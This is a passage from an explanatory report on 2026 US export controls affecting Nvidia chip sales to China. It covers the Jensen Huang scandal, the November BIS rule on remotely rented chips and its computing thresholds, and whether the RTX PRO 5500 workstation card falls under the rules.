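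Nvidia stands to gain a great deal from looser limits. Kress told investors in 2025 that losing the Chinese market would have a "material adverse impact" on the business. The Standard reported that the company spent nearly $1.9 million on lobbying in the first half of that year, compared with $640,000 in all of 2024. In one month it hired three outside firms with 21 lobbyists.

Shilov (2026) reports in *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* that Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, has since questioned Nvidia's part in developing new export rules and its donation to President Trump's White House ballroom project. This criticism is a good reason to look for outside evidence on market share and on the benefits of Chinese dependence, where Nvidia is both the main source and the main beneficiary. It does not make the company's factual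 claims false, and the claim about the age of the speed limit is easy to check.

Nvidia's tone changed within a month of the "outdated" remark. After Huang resigned, it said it was expanding its compliance programmes to strengthen oversight of how customers buy, deploy and access its technology. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted its new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". The board also set up a committee on national security and export controls, and Nvidia's compliance teams now report to it directly.

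*Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Zhang Xiaorong, director of a technology research institute in Beijing. Zhang thought the compliance committee would make Nvidia look safer but might lead it to restrict itself and gradually lose its competitive edge. Nvidia has not withdrawn its argument against the export limits, but scrutiny over where its chips end up puts it in a weaker position to ask for looser ones, whatever the merits of its case.

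## What Washington did after the order, and how Beijing answered

Washington said little or nothing in public about the orders for the RTX PRO 5500 workstation card. In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If Nvidia has capped the RTX PRO 5500's speed, the new rule does not cover the card and probably makes it more valuable to Chinese buyers. Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after BIS issued the rule, but it is not known to have taken any against the card.

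### Few words about the card itself

The White House, the Commerce Department and members of Congress have made no known statement about the orders. One reason may be that a bigger Nvidia story broke nine days after the Reuters report. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US officials saw Jensen Huang as the target of a Chinese spy plot. According to press reports, US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a Chinese executive close to him, was an intelligence asset who helped China get advanced Nvidia chips. She had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought from Nvidia and was suspected of smuggling chips into China.

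Nvidia had reinstated Jensen Huang by 24 November, less than two weeks after he resigned, according to *Reinstated Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang must still face China congressional and Senate* (Morales, 2026). In his written testimony for the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied ever giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

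The scandal drew Congress's attention to smuggling, foreign data centres and the licensed H200 sales. On 12 November Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the Senate and House tax committees, opened an investigation into those sales. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they told Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to preserve all records of Nvidia's licence applications. The government collects a 25% tariff when H200s made in Taiwan enter the United States for inspection on their way to China, and Wyden and Neal call this an unconstitutional export tax. At the reported price of $27,000, the tariff could come to $6,750 a chip. A card that needs no licence does not have to pass through the United States, so the government would collect nothing from the Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500.

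Other lawmakers focused on enforcement. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote to Lutnick that the United States could not keep its lead in AI if his department "fails to enforce its own controls", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Republicans joined the criticism after losing heavily in the November elections. Representative Don Bacon said in a television discussion taped on 3 December that Congress had to find out what Nvidia had sent to China and whether Lutnick had authorised it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). Representative Mike Turner complained that the administration was not sharing information with the House. Bacon's question about authorisation makes sense for the H200, but a card that stays below the limits can be exported without government authorisation.

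Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee the same day. Senators asked about smuggling, Megaspeed and Alice Huang, according to Hendrix's summary in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Jensen Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. His written statement was milder than the company's "outdated" remark in October. In it, he repeated the argument that the world's AI should run on American technology, but added that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else. He also wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

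### Where the November rule came from

BIS's rule on rented chips came after the order but was not a response to it. In August, two months before the Reuters story, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported plans for such a rule, which officials might share with industry as soon as September.

The scandal may have affected the rule's timing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Shortly before the rule appeared, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Both accounts are consistent with the scandal giving officials a strong reason to finish a rule they had planned for months.

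The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, under an executive order.) BIS gave no reason for the arrangement. Lutnick was also under pressure at the time over his family's firm, which the New York Times had linked to a Malaysian data centre that may serve Tencent, according to Stanciuc's *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (2026).

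### Which data centres need a licence

Until November, US export controls largely did not cover renting out a chip. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The new rule keeps much of that position, but it controls the delivery of the chips to the data centre based on who will use them.

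The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence if an exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is located. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

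"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. At a TPP of 15,832 each, the number of H200s that fits under the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757

At the reported price, 757 H200s would cost about $20 million. They could train a small model in days. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they would take about eight months to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The threshold therefore allows modest rentals, but not rentals as large as developers of the most advanced models need.

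BIS counts "linked" data centres together when it applies the threshold, so a provider cannot avoid it simply by using several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that sites are linked if their network connections let them share work as a single system. Two linked sites that each rented 500 H200s to Chinese customers would need a licence because their combined TPP would be 15.8 million, but they would not need one if they were unlinked.

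The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show a user. This could matter a good deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose apps depend on such systems. But the same chips can also train a language model, so a provider relying on the exemption would need to know what its customer is running.

Under a second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Four of the five countries are in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rent most of their foreign computing power.

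The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips at overseas* (2026) incorrectly reported that the rule itself would take effect in 90 days. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could still amend the rule.

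### The liability Nvidia warned about

Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule that could expose them to*). It already required its cloud partners to earn most of their revenue outside China.

The risk extends beyond the company that first exports the chips. If a Malaysian provider buys 2,000 H200s for local customers and a year later starts renting all of them to a Chinese company, the rule requires the provider to apply for a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even for an owner who took no part in the original sale. Foreign-made servers are also covered, because the allowance US rules often make for a small share of American content in foreign products does not apply here.

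Providers that were already above the threshold and do not get a licence in time "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words. Losing access to new Nvidia chips could hurt a cloud company more than a fine.

Morrison Foerster writes that BIS also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. A provider that relied on BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 would have a reasonable defence, but might have to make it in court.

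### Does the rule reach workstation cards?

Whether the rule covers the RTX PRO 5500 depends on the card's AI speed, which Nvidia has not published. The rule covers chips in entry 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and computers and other products that contain those chips. A workstation card is in that entry only if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more.

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million | Covered by the rule |
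|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| RTX PRO 5500, capped | 4,750 | 2,527 | No |
| RTX PRO 5500, uncapped | 6,400–7,200 | 1,670–1,880 | Yes |

If Nvidia has capped the card's performance, a Chinese company can install as many as it can get, at home or abroad. The 5,000 cards that Weimob plans to buy would have a combined TPP of almost 24 million. Without a licence, a foreign data centre using H200s may provide Chinese companies with only about half that much computing power.

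If the card is uncapped, Nvidia is presumably relying on the NAC licence exception, and the rule could cause it serious trouble. The new requirement applies to data centres "wherever located", and fewer than 2,000 uncapped cards would exceed the threshold. On a plain reading, it could cover a data centre in China that ByteDance runs for itself, although BIS's summary of the rule refers to overseas data centres. Lawyers would have to determine whether NAC would still be available in that case.

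Later reports suggest that the rule did not disrupt the orders. On 3 December, two weeks after the rule took effect, 정 still described the card as meeting US export rules, and total Chinese orders had risen. This is modest evidence that Nvidia has capped the card.

The rule should increase demand for the capped card, because Chinese companies can rent fewer Nvidia chips abroad. But the effect is limited, because they rented those chips mainly for training, which the card does poorly.

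The rule may also raise demand by making Chinese alternatives scarcer. It leaves chip designers based in certain places, or with parent companies there, fewer ways to prove to foreign factories that their products are not restricted data-centre chips. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips of its own design, and that plan would take longer or cost more if foreign factories became harder to use.

### The bill in the Senate

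Congress was also considering legislation. Morales mentioned a bill pending in the Senate when the rule came out, probably the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the House version. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the government require a licence for using a controlled chip remotely as well as for shipping it.

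Such a law would give BIS a stronger legal basis for regulating remote use. The November rule has to work through the delivery or transfer of chips, because BIS has long said that remote use is not an export. The bill would let BIS regulate remote use directly, including rentals of chips that were delivered years ago. A court challenge to the rule would then matter less, and a later administration could not remove that power by reinterpreting the word "export".

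If this is the bill Morales meant, it was still not law in mid-November. It is unclear whether the Senate planned to vote on it before the end of the year. Even if it passed, it would not stop a company in China from buying RTX PRO 5500s and running them in its own building.

### Beijing's threat and the leaders' meeting

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November by warning of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access to computing power, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The warning concerned rented chips, not the workstation card.

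The rule took effect on Thursday 19 November, an awkward moment for both governments. President Trump was travelling to China with Lutnick, and a meeting with Xi Jinping was due that day (Ferreira, 2026, *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental and*). Washington could have delayed publication as a concession but did not.

The meeting produced no known agreement on chips. It does not seem to have settled the dispute, because as of 2 December the three Chinese companies were still waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule, according to Reuters's sources.

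Beijing could retaliate by blocking imports of the RTX PRO 5500, as it did with earlier Nvidia cards. But the American rule has made computing power scarcer for Chinese companies, and a ban would make the shortage worse. The buyers do not seem to expect a ban, since their orders kept growing after the ministry's warning.

### How Washington could restrict the card

BIS could lower the TPP limit of 4,800 for all chips. A limit of 4,500 would cover an RTX PRO 5500 capped at 4,750, and a limit of 4,000 would also cover the RTX PRO 5000. Such a change can be quick, since BIS put its January 2026 rule on the H200 into effect within days. But the limit applies to many countries besides China, so exporters would need licences to ship more gaming and workstation cards to those countries as well. Nvidia could also respond by slowing the card again.

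The government could act faster and more quietly by sending Nvidia a letter, as it did for the H20 in April 2025. Lowering the reported memory bandwidth limit from 1,400 to 1,350 GB per second would block exports of the RTX PRO 5500 to China. The timing would matter to Nvidia, because the H20 letter left it with unsold stock. If the government sent the letter before commercial shipments began in early 2027, fewer finished cards would be on their way to China.

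A third approach is to change or reinterpret the exemption for workstation products. BIS could classify this card as a data-centre product, which would need a licence under the present limits. Nvidia could contest that decision by pointing to the card's name, its fan and its ordinary professional customers.

The November rule is a more precise model because it is based on how much computing power a data centre provides and to whom. BIS could extend that test to cards below the present limit. A film studio with 50 capped cards would be far below a threshold of 12 million TPP, while Weimob's planned cluster would need a licence. Unlike a density test for every card, this would not affect ordinary gamers, but a buyer could try to evade it by dividing a large order among several distributors.

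There is no public sign that officials are considering any of these steps for the RTX PRO 5500. In mid-November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the chip curbs, "We just need them enforced", which suggests enforcing the present limits rather than lowering them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule. He said that America's "most advanced AI chips" were not for sale to China, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), but the RTX PRO 5500 is not one of those chips.

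Officials would prepare a letter in private, so the lack of public signs is only weak evidence against one. Lutnick may soon have to answer questions about Nvidia's sales. The Senate Banking Committee wants him to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come voluntarily, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).
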